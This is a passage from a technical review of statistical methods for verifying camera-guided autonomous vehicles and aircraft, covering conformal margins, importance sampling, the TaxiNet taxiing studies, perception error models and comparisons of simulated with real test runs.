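When each test gives a score rather than only a pass or a failure, conformal inference can put an error margin around the surrogate's predictions. Suppose a driver camera is allowed to misjudge the head angle by up to 10 degrees, and its score is 10 minus its error in degrees. Engineers fit a surrogate to some runs and set aside 19 others for calibration. The largest difference between the predicted and simulated scores on those 19 runs is 2.5.

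A new run from the same distribution joins the 19 earlier runs, making 20. If the order of the runs carries no information, each is equally likely to have the largest difference between predicted and actual score, so the new run has it with probability 1/20. The largest difference among the earlier runs was 2.5, so there is a 95% chance that the new run's score lies within 2.5 of its prediction. A predicted score of 4 then gives a range from 1.5 to 6.5, which contains only passes. A predicted score of 1 gives a range from −1.5 to 3.5, which includes both passes and failures.

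The surrogate can be any kind of model. A poor one simply gets a wider margin. In general, with N calibration runs and a permitted miss rate ε, the margin is the k-th smallest difference, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses this formula to decide when to issue a safety alert. If k is larger than N, no finite margin gives the guarantee. Nineteen runs are therefore enough for a miss rate of 5%, but a rate of 1% needs at least 99.

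The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets engineers could have drawn. Any one set of 19 has up to a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of giving a margin that new runs exceed more than 5% of the time. An assurance case rests on one particular set, so it needs a stronger guarantee. If engineers use the largest difference as the margin, the formula for failure-free runs applies again. For 95% confidence that no more than one new run in 1,000 exceeds the margin, they need 2,995 calibration runs, whereas the average guarantee needs only 999.

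*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) also uses a guarantee for one fixed calibration set. It raises the required coverage by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where 1 − β is the confidence and N is the number of runs. This correction is too coarse for rare failures because, at 95% confidence, it shrinks to 0.001 only after about 1.5 million runs.

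Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, used conformal margins to label whole regions of parameter space. They call a region safe if its lowest predicted score is still positive after subtracting the margin, and unsafe if its highest is still negative after adding the margin. Otherwise they split the region and repeat the procedure with new runs in each part.

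The method was tested on simulated vehicles, an F-16's flight control and an artificial pancreas. None of these is a perception system, and even the lane-keeping controller receives the car's position and angle in the lane as numbers. For the requirement that the car settle near the centre of the lane, the method classified 77.2% of the parameter space as safe and 22.0% as unsafe, and left 0.8% undecided.

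The guarantee can fail, as it did for a patient who eats five meals a day. The method classified the whole parameter space as safe at the 95% level, but 6.6% of it was unsafe according to the study's own reference data. The method used only ten runs per region. If it kept half of them for calibration, as the published algorithm requires, the formula requires the sixth smallest of five differences, which does not exist. Five calibration runs can guarantee at most 5/6, or about 83%.

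*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) uses conformal inference to calibrate predictions of whether a system steered from camera images will stay safe. The experiments simulated a racing car, a cart balancing a pole and a small car on a two-lane track, because real recordings contain too few safety violations.

### Testing a suspected region more heavily

Dietrich and colleagues take a region that is safe according to a simplified model and measure how often the system fails there in a more demanding simulation. In their cruise-control example, the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared in the simplified model but at only 3 in the simulation. The failures make up about 0.85% of the region and lie in a thin strip along its edge.

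The method first fits a Gaussian process to learn roughly where the failures are. It then draws a share α of its test runs from the suspected failure strip and the rest from the operational distribution over the whole region. As in the runway study, it gives each result the importance weight p(θ)/q(θ). No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), because a share 1 − α of the runs is drawn from the operational distribution.

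Suppose the strip contains 1% of operation, spread evenly, and half of 1,000 test runs go to it. A failure inside the strip has a weight of about 0.02 and adds 0.00002 to the estimated failure probability. A failure outside has a weight of about 2 and adds 0.002. One failure that the surrogate didn't predict therefore adds about as much to the estimate as 100 that it did.

With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

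Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)),

where Z̄ is the average weighted result, V is its sample variance and N is the number of runs. A bad surrogate makes this limit looser but doesn't invalidate it, which is a major advantage over an estimate computed from the surrogate's predictions alone.

In the second example, a simulated drone with 12 state variables, the learned failure region missed some failures, but the limit still held. After a million runs, the limit was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary random sampling and a reference value of 0.0137 from 100 million runs. The limit is tighter than the one from random sampling, but the difference would rarely change a safety decision.

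If a region contains no failures, this formula requires more runs than the simple test. With the drone study's α of 0.15, it would require about 10,100 failure-free runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻³, while the simple test would require 2,995.

### Many parameters, small pockets and missing causes

The 3/p formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but the number of runs needed to learn an accurate boundary does. On a toy problem with two parameters, a car climbing a hill, Fan and colleagues' most efficient method ended with 364 regions, or 36,400 runs at 100 per region. The simpler of the two face simulators used for driver monitoring has 13 parameters. Splitting a region once along every parameter produces four parts with two parameters, but 8,192 with 13. At 100 images per part and 20 seconds per image, that split would take 190 days to render.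 Esposito and Picchiami criticise the method for this growth in the number of parts.

Narrow failure pockets become harder to find as the number of parameters grows. A pocket that spans 5% of each parameter's range fills 0.25% of a two-parameter space, and about 1,200 uniformly random runs have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. With six parameters, a pocket spanning 5% of each range would take about 190 million runs for the same chance. A surrogate doesn't remove this problem, since it can only interpolate between tests.

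Under an even distribution, one pocket that small would hardly affect the overall failure rate, but in service the same conditions can recur for the same people. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is to a particular airport, and the runway detector fails on every one of them. An overall limit of 10⁻³ allows this, even though every crew landing there would lose the detector. The 95% in conformal inference is also an average over conditions. Fan and colleagues note that a guarantee for each condition is much stronger and hard to obtain without further assumptions. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) similarly distinguishes covering most of the probability from getting a region's shape right, which requires extra conditions on the region's geometry and the density of the samples.

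Omitting a parameter from the surrogate is less serious than omitting it from the simulator. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) points out that conformal intervals stay valid whatever simplifications went into the predictor. If the simulator varies the rain and the surrogate omits it, the calibration runs still include the effect of rain, and the margin widens accordingly.

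That protection lasts only while rain is as frequent in service as in the calibration runs. Suppose a detector fails on 20% of images in rain and 0.1% in dry weather. The overall failure rate is 2.1% if it rains 10% of the time, and 4.1% on a wetter route where it rains 20% of the time. If the simulator never draws rain, every method in this section would give a failure rate of 0.1%, which is correct for the simulator because f describes only what happens there.

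The assurance company DNV, in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, describes the limits from Dietrich and colleagues' method as conditional on both the simulator and the assumed operating distribution. Two simulators can give different results for the same test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) trains surrogates to predict such disagreements and discards a test if the predicted probability of disagreement exceeds 70%. This speeds up the search for failures that several simulators agree on. An estimate of the overall failure probability would have to include the discarded tests, because the conditions they represent still occur in service.

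## From image errors to aircraft movement in camera-guided taxiing

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that helps an aircraft taxi along the centreline of a runway. It uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A simple controller steers the aircraft using these two estimates, and the next image shows the runway from the new position.

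For taxiing, an authority needs to know how often the aircraft leaves the runway, and, as with the runway detector, an error rate per image doesn't show this. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tested TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing. Its average error was 1.2 metres in distance and 7.9 degrees in heading, while Boeing's requirement lets the aircraft stray only 1.5 metres from the centreline. Errors of this size do little harm if they alternate between sides of the centreline, because the controller soon corrects each one, but repeated errors on the same side can take the aircraft off the runway.

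### Four thousand simulated runs

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the whole loop in X-Plane using the VerifAI toolkit. Engineers give VerifAI a range of conditions, here written in the Scenic language. VerifAI draws tests from that range, runs the simulator and scores each run by how close it came to breaking the requirement. A search algorithm can use the scores to choose further tests.

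The researchers varied six parameters: the time of day (6:00 to 18:00), the type of cloud, the amount of rain, and the aircraft's starting distance along the runway, offset from the centreline (up to 8 metres) and heading (up to 30 degrees off). Each run lasted 30 seconds. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft passed 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1% of runs. Fremont and colleagues then repeated failing cases using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, and the aircraft always passed. The controller was therefore good enough, and the network's errors had caused the failures.

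Some of the causes were easy to find. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also failed about 1,450 metres along the test runway, where another runway crosses it and the markings disappear. Aircraft that started near there typically veered off the runway.

The afternoon failures were harder to explain. At 2 pm the aircraft did worse under a clear sky than under dark cloud, although the clear images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appears in the camera images from shortly after noon. They ran new tests under a clear sky, varying only the time of day, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. Without shadows, the strong swings in afternoon performance disappeared.

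This experiment is better evidence of a cause than a learned rule would be. A rule learner given the same results might well have produced "after 13:00 and no clouds". That rule describes the shadow only indirectly, and it could be wrong on a runway pointing in another direction.

The 9.1% is not a hazard rate for real taxiing either. Only about one simulated run in 13 started in the worst stretch, between 1,350 and 1,500 metres, but an aircraft taxiing the full length of the runway always crosses it. However, few real runs would start 8 metres off the centreline.

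Retraining helped a lot. Each new training set was the same size as the original one.

| Training images | Runs that passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the tested range | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The network in the last row rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. Adding failures to an existing training set was even less reliable. Fremont and colleagues took the network that passed 82% of runs and trained it further with 20% more images. It then passed 85% of runs when the added images showed random scenes, but only 73% when they all showed the intersection. Concentrating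 on a known failure region can therefore make the whole system worse, and testers can detect this only with a new set of complete runs. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment.

### Shapes around the safe region

NASA's tool SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) turns such results into simple geometric shapes. It fits a surrogate made of regression trees to the first runs, then chooses new runs mostly near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. Finally, it fits a shape such as a rectangle or an ellipse to the boundary. With starting offset c and heading h, an ellipse gives a rule of the form

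((c − c₀)/a)² + ((h − h₀)/b)² ≤ 1,

which a computer on the aircraft can check almost instantly. A shape can also capture combinations that separate limits miss. An aircraft to the left of the line and pointing right is already returning to it, while one pointing left is moving further away.

He, Yu and colleagues, in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, applied SYSAI to a taxiing system called ACT. ACT runs in X-Plane and has the same layout as TaxiNet, with a wing camera, a network that estimates the same two quantities, and a simple controller.

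| Parameters varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting offset and heading | A closed boundary around the safe starting positions |
| Image brightness and contrast | A curved boundary; most failing runs veered left and ended in the grass |
| Position of a 10-pixel black square, standing for dirt on the lens | Little effect in most places, a large one near the horizon and the front wheel |
| Time of day | High success from about 9:00 to 13:00, then a sharp drop when a shadow falls on the runway |

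The shadow result agrees with the VerifAI study, although both come from the same simulator. The success rates are not comparable, because He and colleagues allowed a deviation of 40 feet (12 metres) in the time-of-day test, eight times Boeing's limit. In one of their runs, the aircraft ran out of fuel and never moved. Their plot marks this run as unsuccessful, although the camera settings did not cause the failure, and a surrogate trained on it would wrongly link those settings to failure.

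Each run in the camera tests covered 1,500 consecutive images. He and colleagues call the number of runs very low but do not state it, and they do not report how often the fitted shapes misclassify new runs. The shapes are useful for diagnosis, but these results are not enough to calculate an upper limit on the surrogate gap.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) builds the shapes and thresholds into a monitor that runs on the aircraft. When dirt covers a sensitive part of the image, for example, the monitor switches to a second network, which does worse overall but is less affected by dirt. If neither network is suitable, a conventional fallback system takes over.

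Two of the monitor's rules show how hard it is to get the details right. One allows ACT to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. But He and Schumann report that performance drops after 14:00, and He and colleagues put the drop at 13:00, so the permitted hours include at least 30 minutes of poor performance. The other detects when an aircraft has been on the right side of the runway and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds. It uses the network's own estimates of position and heading, so it will not detect the problem if the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline.

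He and Schumann connect this work to 19 certification objectives from guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in 2021. These include choosing performance metrics, assessing system safety, recording the range of inputs and reducing the remaining risk. They write that SYSAI can address most of the objectives, but they don't discuss each one. The link is clearest for the two objectives on risk reduction, which the monitor serves directly. It is weaker for the objective on "quantifiable generalization guarantees", because a fitted boundary without a measured error rate does not provide such a guarantee.

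### Ten wrong images in a row

He and Schumann also found that both of ACT's networks steered the aircraft satisfactorily, even though each made noticeable errors in part of its range. The controller compensated for these errors, but an invented example shows when it could not.

Suppose a taxi run produces 1,500 images and the aircraft strays too far only after the network misreads ten in a row. Network A misreads 5% of images, an average of 75 per run, and its errors are independent. The chance that it misreads ten given images is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. A sequence of ten can start at 1,491 places in a run, so the aircraft strays too far in about one run in seven billion.

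Network B is wrong on 0.2% of images. Its errors come from a shadow that appears in one run in ten and spoils 30 images in a row, so the aircraft strays in 10% of runs. Anyone who compared the two networks on separate still images would choose B, because it makes 25 times fewer errors than A.

### A statistical model in place of the camera

A perception error model replaces the camera and network with a table or formula that gives the probability of each output in each situation. The simulation then runs without images, which makes it much faster. Engineers can also build the model from real images, which avoids unrealistic rendering.

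Păsăreanu and colleagues made such a model for TaxiNet. They divided position into five bands across the taxiway and heading into straight, left and right, and counted how often the network confused one band with another. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network gave the correct heading 67.5% of the time and "pointing left" 30.4% of the time. These probabilities, together with a simple controller and a model of the aircraft's motion, form a Markov chain, in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current state.

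Their published probabilities allow a calculation by hand. An aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight should keep going, but the network's errors make it turn right 26.6% of the time. In the next step it is right of centre and pointing right, and it should turn back. It does so 76% of the time, but in 19.9% of cases it continues and reaches the outer band. There it continues again 17.2% of the time and leaves the taxiway. The probability of this path is

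0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.9%.

The multiplication assumes that the network's errors at each step are independent once the aircraft's position and heading are known. If a shadow caused the first wrong turn and is still in view, the later errors are more likely. If each had a probability of 80%, the result would be 17%.

The assumption that images are independent also affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added. It checks the activity of the network's neurons for patterns that go with large errors, and it rejects 17.9% of images. After ten rejections in a row, the system stops. If rejections are independent, the chance that ten given images are all rejected is 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million, so the study reports a very low probability of stopping. But a shadow that causes every image to be rejected for several seconds would stop the aircraft every time. Păsăreanu and colleagues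 state that they assume independent images and an unchanging distribution, and they call relaxing this assumption an important task for future research.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, used a perception error model for emergency braking in a car. They ran an obstacle detector on real road images from the KITTI dataset and recorded which of 37,498 obstacles it found. They then trained a small network to predict the probability of detection from the obstacle's type, position, angle and how much of it was hidden. This network replaced the detector in CARLA simulations where a car following another at 70 km/h had to brake.

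None of 10,000 ordinary simulations ended in a crash. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore made misses more likely at the distances where they matter, and corrected for this with importance weights. About half of these simulations ended in a crash, and the estimated crash probability after weighting was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

That figure is far too low to believe for a real car. The model draws each image's result independently, given the obstacle's position and the other variables. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that it omits weather, time of day and reflections from the road, all of which can affect many images in a row. If low sun blinded the camera throughout the braking phase in one such encounter in a million, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times the estimate. The model also predicts only misses, so it can't be used to estimate how often a false detection would make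 the car brake unnecessarily.

### Lighting that lasts for the whole run

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured part of what the independence assumption hides. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark. TaxiNet judged the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They made a separate error model for each lighting condition and calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far within 40 steps. These probabilities are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight.

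| Lighting | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Chosen at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of putting all the images into one table, which wrongly assumes that the light can change between day and night from one image to the next. That result overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by nearly half.

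The average hardly changes, however. If both studies used the same images, the two accuracies and the 70% overall accuracy that Păsăreanu and colleagues found imply that about 57% of the images are dark. If 57% of runs were dark throughout and the rest bright, the aircraft would stray in about 33% of all runs, close to the 30.7% in the table. Here, the single table mainly leaves out the information an engineer needs to restrict operation. Taxiing only in bright light would reduce the modelled risk from 31% to 3%.

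Even the separate models treat images as independent within each kind of lighting, so they would not capture the effect of a shadow or a stretch of worn paint that stays in view for several seconds. To capture it, a model would have to include the shadow or worn paint as a separate condition, or use probabilities that depend on the previous error as well as the aircraft's position. Estimating these probabilities requires image sequences from complete taxi runs.

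### Working back to a requirement for the network

Engineers can also start from an acceptable failure probability and calculate how good the perception system has to be. Suppose the aircraft in the invented example may stray in at most one run in 10,000. The network can then be wrong on up to 19% of images if errors are independent, but on only two in a million if they come in bursts of 30. A requirement on the error rate is therefore of little use unless it also limits how long errors last.

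Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, developed a faster way to do this calculation by simulation. Let η stand for the properties of a perception system, such as its field of view. The aim is to find every η for which

P_fail(η) < γ,

where P_fail is the failure probability of the whole system and γ is the highest acceptable value. The obvious method is to run thousands of simulations at every point on a grid. Katz and colleagues instead let each result count partly towards neighbouring points, and they stop testing a point once they are 95% confident that it is safe.

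The main example is a camera that detects other aircraft so that a collision-avoidance system can steer away. The properties are the field of view and two numbers that describe how detection gets worse with distance. A full grid tested 3,528 combinations with 10,000 simulated encounters each, or about 35 million encounters. On a simpler problem, balancing a pendulum by camera, the method found most of the safe combinations after 500 simulations, compared with 4.4 million for the grid.

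The acceptable probability of a near mid-air collision in the example was 30%, which made failures easy to sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives the target for large transport aircraft as at most 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Showing a probability that low by direct simulation would take about three billion failure-free runs for a single combination. The result also applies only to the kinds of error included in the model. In the pendulum example, these are random errors that average out to zero, so the calculated limits do not apply to a network whose estimates are consistently shifted in one direction by a shadow.

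Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, do not assume that errors are independent. For each region of a vehicle's possible positions and headings, they calculate a set of safe network outputs. The vehicle stays safe as long as every output is inside the set for its region, even if all the errors are in the same direction. They then measure how often the real network's outputs fall inside these sets.

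In simulated tests on a lane-following car and a farm robot, more than 90% of outputs were inside the safe set in some regions. That is encouraging for a designer, but if 10% of outputs fall outside, the guarantee does not hold for about 150 images in a run of 1,500. The network's outputs fell outside the set more often in some of the safest situations, such as when the car was centred and aligned with the lane. Mistakes matter less there, so a count of violations alone would exaggerate the danger.

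### Comparisons with real aircraft

All the taxi runs in the VerifAI and SYSAI studies used X-Plane, and newer work on taxiing and landing also relies heavily on simulators. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) used simulated images for its taxiing study. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents datasets for camera-based landing, notes that earlier studies typically use private data or a single simulator and rarely describe their operational design domain in detail. Outsiders can therefore seldom check whether an error model from one study fits images from another.

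Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, offer a way to make that check. They estimate a range for each error probability in one environment and calculate the lowest probability of a safe run that those ranges allow. They then collect data in a new environment and calculate how likely it is that the new error probabilities fall inside the old ranges. The result might be that the ranges hold in the new environment with 90% probability, and that if they do, at least 99% of runs there are safe.

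If the ranges came from X-Plane and the new data from real taxi runs, this method would express the sim-to-real gap in terms that an assurance case could use directly. Peper and colleagues have applied it only to an artificial navigation task and a toy problem in which a car climbs a hill. Their model also samples the environment anew at every step, so lighting that lasts for a whole run would cause the same problem as it does with the single table for TaxiNet.

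*FalconWing* (2025) compares ten real landing attempts by a very light, camera-guided indoor aircraft with simulator replays from the same starting states. All ten simulated landings succeeded, touching down an average of 0.37 metres from the centreline, compared with 0.15 metres for a controller that received the true position. Pairing the attempts tests the whole control loop, including errors that persist from one image to the next. But even ten successful real landings would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 26%.

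## Whether simulated failures recur with real sensors

Engineers can test a failure-region rule by pairing real and simulated runs, as the FalconWing study did with landings. Each pair has one of four results: both pass, both fail, only the simulated run fails (a false alarm), or only the real run fails (false confidence).

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that report all four counts. In the 235 studies they reviewed, the most common measures compare sensor data or perception scores (107 studies) and the vehicle's speed or path (96). Only eight studies report a pass/fail rate or how often a human had to take over.

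### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested cases found in simulation at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. Their car ran Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software that finds obstacles by applying neural networks to lidar data. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Three parameters control when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they pause. A run counts as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian come within 2.5 metres of each other.

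About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to repeat on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. In simulation, two of the seven were unsafe, three were marginal (safe, but with parameter values close to those of unsafe cases), and two were safe and surrounded by safe cases.

| Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Closest distance on the track |
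|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1.91–2.23 m | 8 | 5 | 1.58–6.19 m |
| Marginal | 4.05–5.85 m | 10 | 1 | 1.94–14.38 m |
| Safe | 5.45–5.95 m | 5 | 0 | 2.79–9.00 m |

One of the five unsafe runs in the top row ended in a collision. The unsafe run in the middle row came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although the simulator had predicted 5.85. Repeats of the same case also differed widely. In five runs of one marginal case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, so a single simulated distance is weak evidence of how close any one real run will come.

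The simulator was still useful for choosing track tests. If its predictions had been unrelated to the track results and the runs were independent, a split as uneven as five of eight against one of 15 would occur in fewer than one experiment in 100.

It is much less clear how often simulated failures recur. Five of eight runs is 62.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 91%. The eight runs repeat only two cases, both from the same cluster of failures. Fremont and colleagues left out another group of failures, with long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. The 62.5% is therefore not an estimate of the recurrence rate for simulated failures in general.

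### The cases the simulator passed

The argument that a car is safe outside a failure region depends on the cases that pass in simulation. On the track, one of 15 runs of these cases was unsafe, which is compatible with a true unsafe rate from 0.2% to 32%. For the five runs of the two clearly safe cases, the 95% upper limit on that rate is 45%.

Even a low rate of false confidence can matter because passes are so common. Suppose that 62.5% of the simulated failures are real and that 1% of the simulated passes are unsafe in reality. Since the simulator fails 2% of cases, the overall rate of unsafe runs is

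0.02 × 62.5% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.25% + 0.98% ≈ 2.2%.

About 44% of the real failures would then lie in conditions that passed in simulation, so excluding the whole simulated failure region would not remove any of them.

Showing that fewer than 1% of the passes are unsafe would take about 300 track runs on randomly chosen cases, all without a failure. In this study, eight people needed half a day for setup and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 300 runs would take 12 half-days after setup. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are unsafe would take about 120 half-days.

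### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Some of the differences came from the experiment itself. The dummy's platform had no suitable automatic trigger, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. GPS errors could shift the car's starting position. The simulator may also have contributed, since it produced fewer lidar points and may have modelled a slight uphill slope badly. Apollo also ran on different computers in the two settings, which can change its timing.

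Fremont and colleagues took the parameter values achieved in four track runs and simulated each set five times, to reduce the effect of the imprecise trigger. They compared the car's paths by their worst mismatch, counting either one metre or one second as 1. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on average, while repeated simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4. They conclude that their simulator is not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

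Only one of the six unsafe runs was a perception failure. In that run, which ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. After replaying the track data, Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the others to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first, and the last to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

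The experiment produced one perception failure in eight runs of the cases predicted to be unsafe, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53%. The diagnosis covers only the track runs, so it doesn't show whether Apollo lost the pedestrian in the simulated version of the same case. The simulated and real runs could have been unsafe for different reasons.

### Searching recordings for the same scene

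Restaging scenes is slow, and car companies already hold large collections of labelled recordings. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* describes a way to search such a collection for scenes that match a Scenic program. If the program describes a simulated failure, engineers can run the network on the matching real images and check whether it fails on them too.

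A recorded scene matches a program if the program could have generated it, however unlikely that would have been. For example, a program might place another car 4 to 10 metres ahead of the camera car and outside any intersection. The search turns each condition into an equation or inequality, and a solver checks these against the recorded positions and headings. The solver might first check whether the camera car is on a road, then whether it points along the road, and then whether the other car is at a permitted distance. If a check fails, the search tries pairing the program's cars with other recorded objects. A scene can match even if it contains objects that the program doesn't include.

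The researchers tried this on 700 images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, choosing only images with at most four labelled objects. Three people searched the same images by hand.

| Scene | Matches found by the search | Matches all three people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection, facing the camera car or side-on to it | 58 | 42 |
| Two vehicles in an intersection, crossing the camera car's path | 7 | 5 |
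| Camera car driving against traffic, another vehicle within 10 m | 2 | 0 |
| Four vehicles on a two-lane road, two in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the lane on the right | 0 | 0 |

The search found every image that the three people had agreed on. Most of its additional matches were correct, but eight of the 58 pedestrian scenes were wrong because of bad labels. In one kind of error, the label put the pedestrian in the intersection when the image showed them on the pavement nearby.

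The researchers searched for matching images but did not run a perception network on them, so they did not recheck any simulated failure. They call that step straightforward. Running a network on 58 images is easy, but getting enough images for a rare condition is harder.

If only two recorded images match a scene description and a network fails on both, its true failure rate on such scenes could still be as low as 22%. Estimating a rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 independent matches. One of the failure rules that Kim and colleagues learned from Grand Theft Auto V applies to at most 0.44% of the game's scenes for its scenario. Even if every recorded image showed that scenario, with the same mixture of conditions as the game, finding 100 matches would take at least 23,000 images. For the rule that covers one scene in 180,000, it would take 18 million images.

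Real recordings could contain even fewer matches, because a fleet records mostly ordinary traffic. Many matches may also be consecutive images of the same car, which add little independent evidence. The search took between 7 and 40 minutes for 700 labels. At that rate, a million labels would take between one and six weeks without parallel computing.

The labels restrict which rules engineers can check. The nuScenes labels used here give only each object's position, heading and type, and the search ignores any feature missing from the labels. If a rule specifies a car model, a colour and a distance, the search returns cars of every model and colour at that distance, so a low failure rate among them would not refute the rule.

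Real scenes that match a rule can also be distributed differently from the simulated ones. Suppose a network often fails on cars 4 metres away but rarely on cars 10 metres away. If the simulator spreads cars evenly over that range while most real matches are near 10 metres, the real failure rate will be lower even if the simulator reproduces each scene perfectly. To account for this, engineers would need to compare the two rates at each distance or reweight the results so that both sets have the same mix of distances.

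### The same answer from different parts of the image

A network can give the same answer on real and simulated images while relying on different evidence in each. Safaei and colleagues tested how closely agreement in answers is related to agreement in evidence. They used 96 real images from KITTI and ten image generators that each produced a synthetic copy of every scene. They ran three fixed networks on the real and synthetic images. One predicted a steering angle, one marked the area where the car could drive, and one marked lane lines.

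To find what a network relies on, an algorithm looks for a small change to the image that shifts the network's output by about 0.1. The pixels that change most are those that matter most to the answer. Safaei and colleagues average these changes over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, which gives a map M for each image. The distance between the maps for a real image and its copy is

D = (1/256) × Σ (M_real − M_copy)²,

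with the sum taken over all 256 cells. A small D means that the network relied on similar parts of both images.

The measured rank correlations between output agreement and D are close to zero. They would be strongly negative if agreement in output guaranteed agreement in evidence.

| Network | Correlation on 96 pairs | 95% interval | Correlation on 60 pairs from other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 | −0.07 |
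| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 | −0.02 |

For steering, the main result even points the wrong way: greater agreement in output went with slightly less agreement in evidence.

A weak correlation could also mean that D measures nothing useful, so Safaei and colleagues built a test case with a known answer. They trained one version of the steering network to read the angle from a small patch planted in the corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. Both versions agreed equally well with the original network's output. The map for the version that read the patch was 3.5 times as concentrated on the patch as expected by chance, and it was about twice as far from the original network's map as the other version's map was. D can therefore detect a network that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, at least for steering.

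It is less reliable for ranking generators. When Safaei and colleagues made the maps by a second method, the distances from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.87 for drivable area but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. The network's outputs on the copies also agreed poorly with its outputs on the real scenes. On scales where 1 means full agreement, the averages were 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. Output and evidence might be more closely related for a simulator that reproduces the network's outputs well.

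Suspicious cases were only slightly more common than expected by chance. In 14.8% of the 2,880 comparisons, the copy scored well on appearance and output but the evidence had moved, compared with the 13.5% expected if the two were unrelated.

Safaei and colleagues call their framework "a validation diagnostic rather than a standalone safety certificate". A large D is a reason to inspect a scene or distrust a simulated pass, but a small D removes only one of several concerns. They did not test whether failures are more likely to recur when D is small, which a user of failure rules would most want to know.

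### Rendered cabins rebuilt in a real car

A more direct test is to recreate the rendered scene with real objects. Sorokin and Friedl did this in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), using a BMW prototype that describes the inside of a car and answers questions such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt or whether there is a suitcase on the back seat. Their simulator has named settings for the driver's build and expression, the position of a phone, the lighting and various objects.

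Researchers recreated 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle, including some that the system had described correctly and some that it had not. Three people played the driver, and a doll stood in for the baby. Recreating the scenes took up to six hours, which was far less work per scene than the track tests. Three other people compared the pictures and judged that every real scene matched its rendered counterpart.

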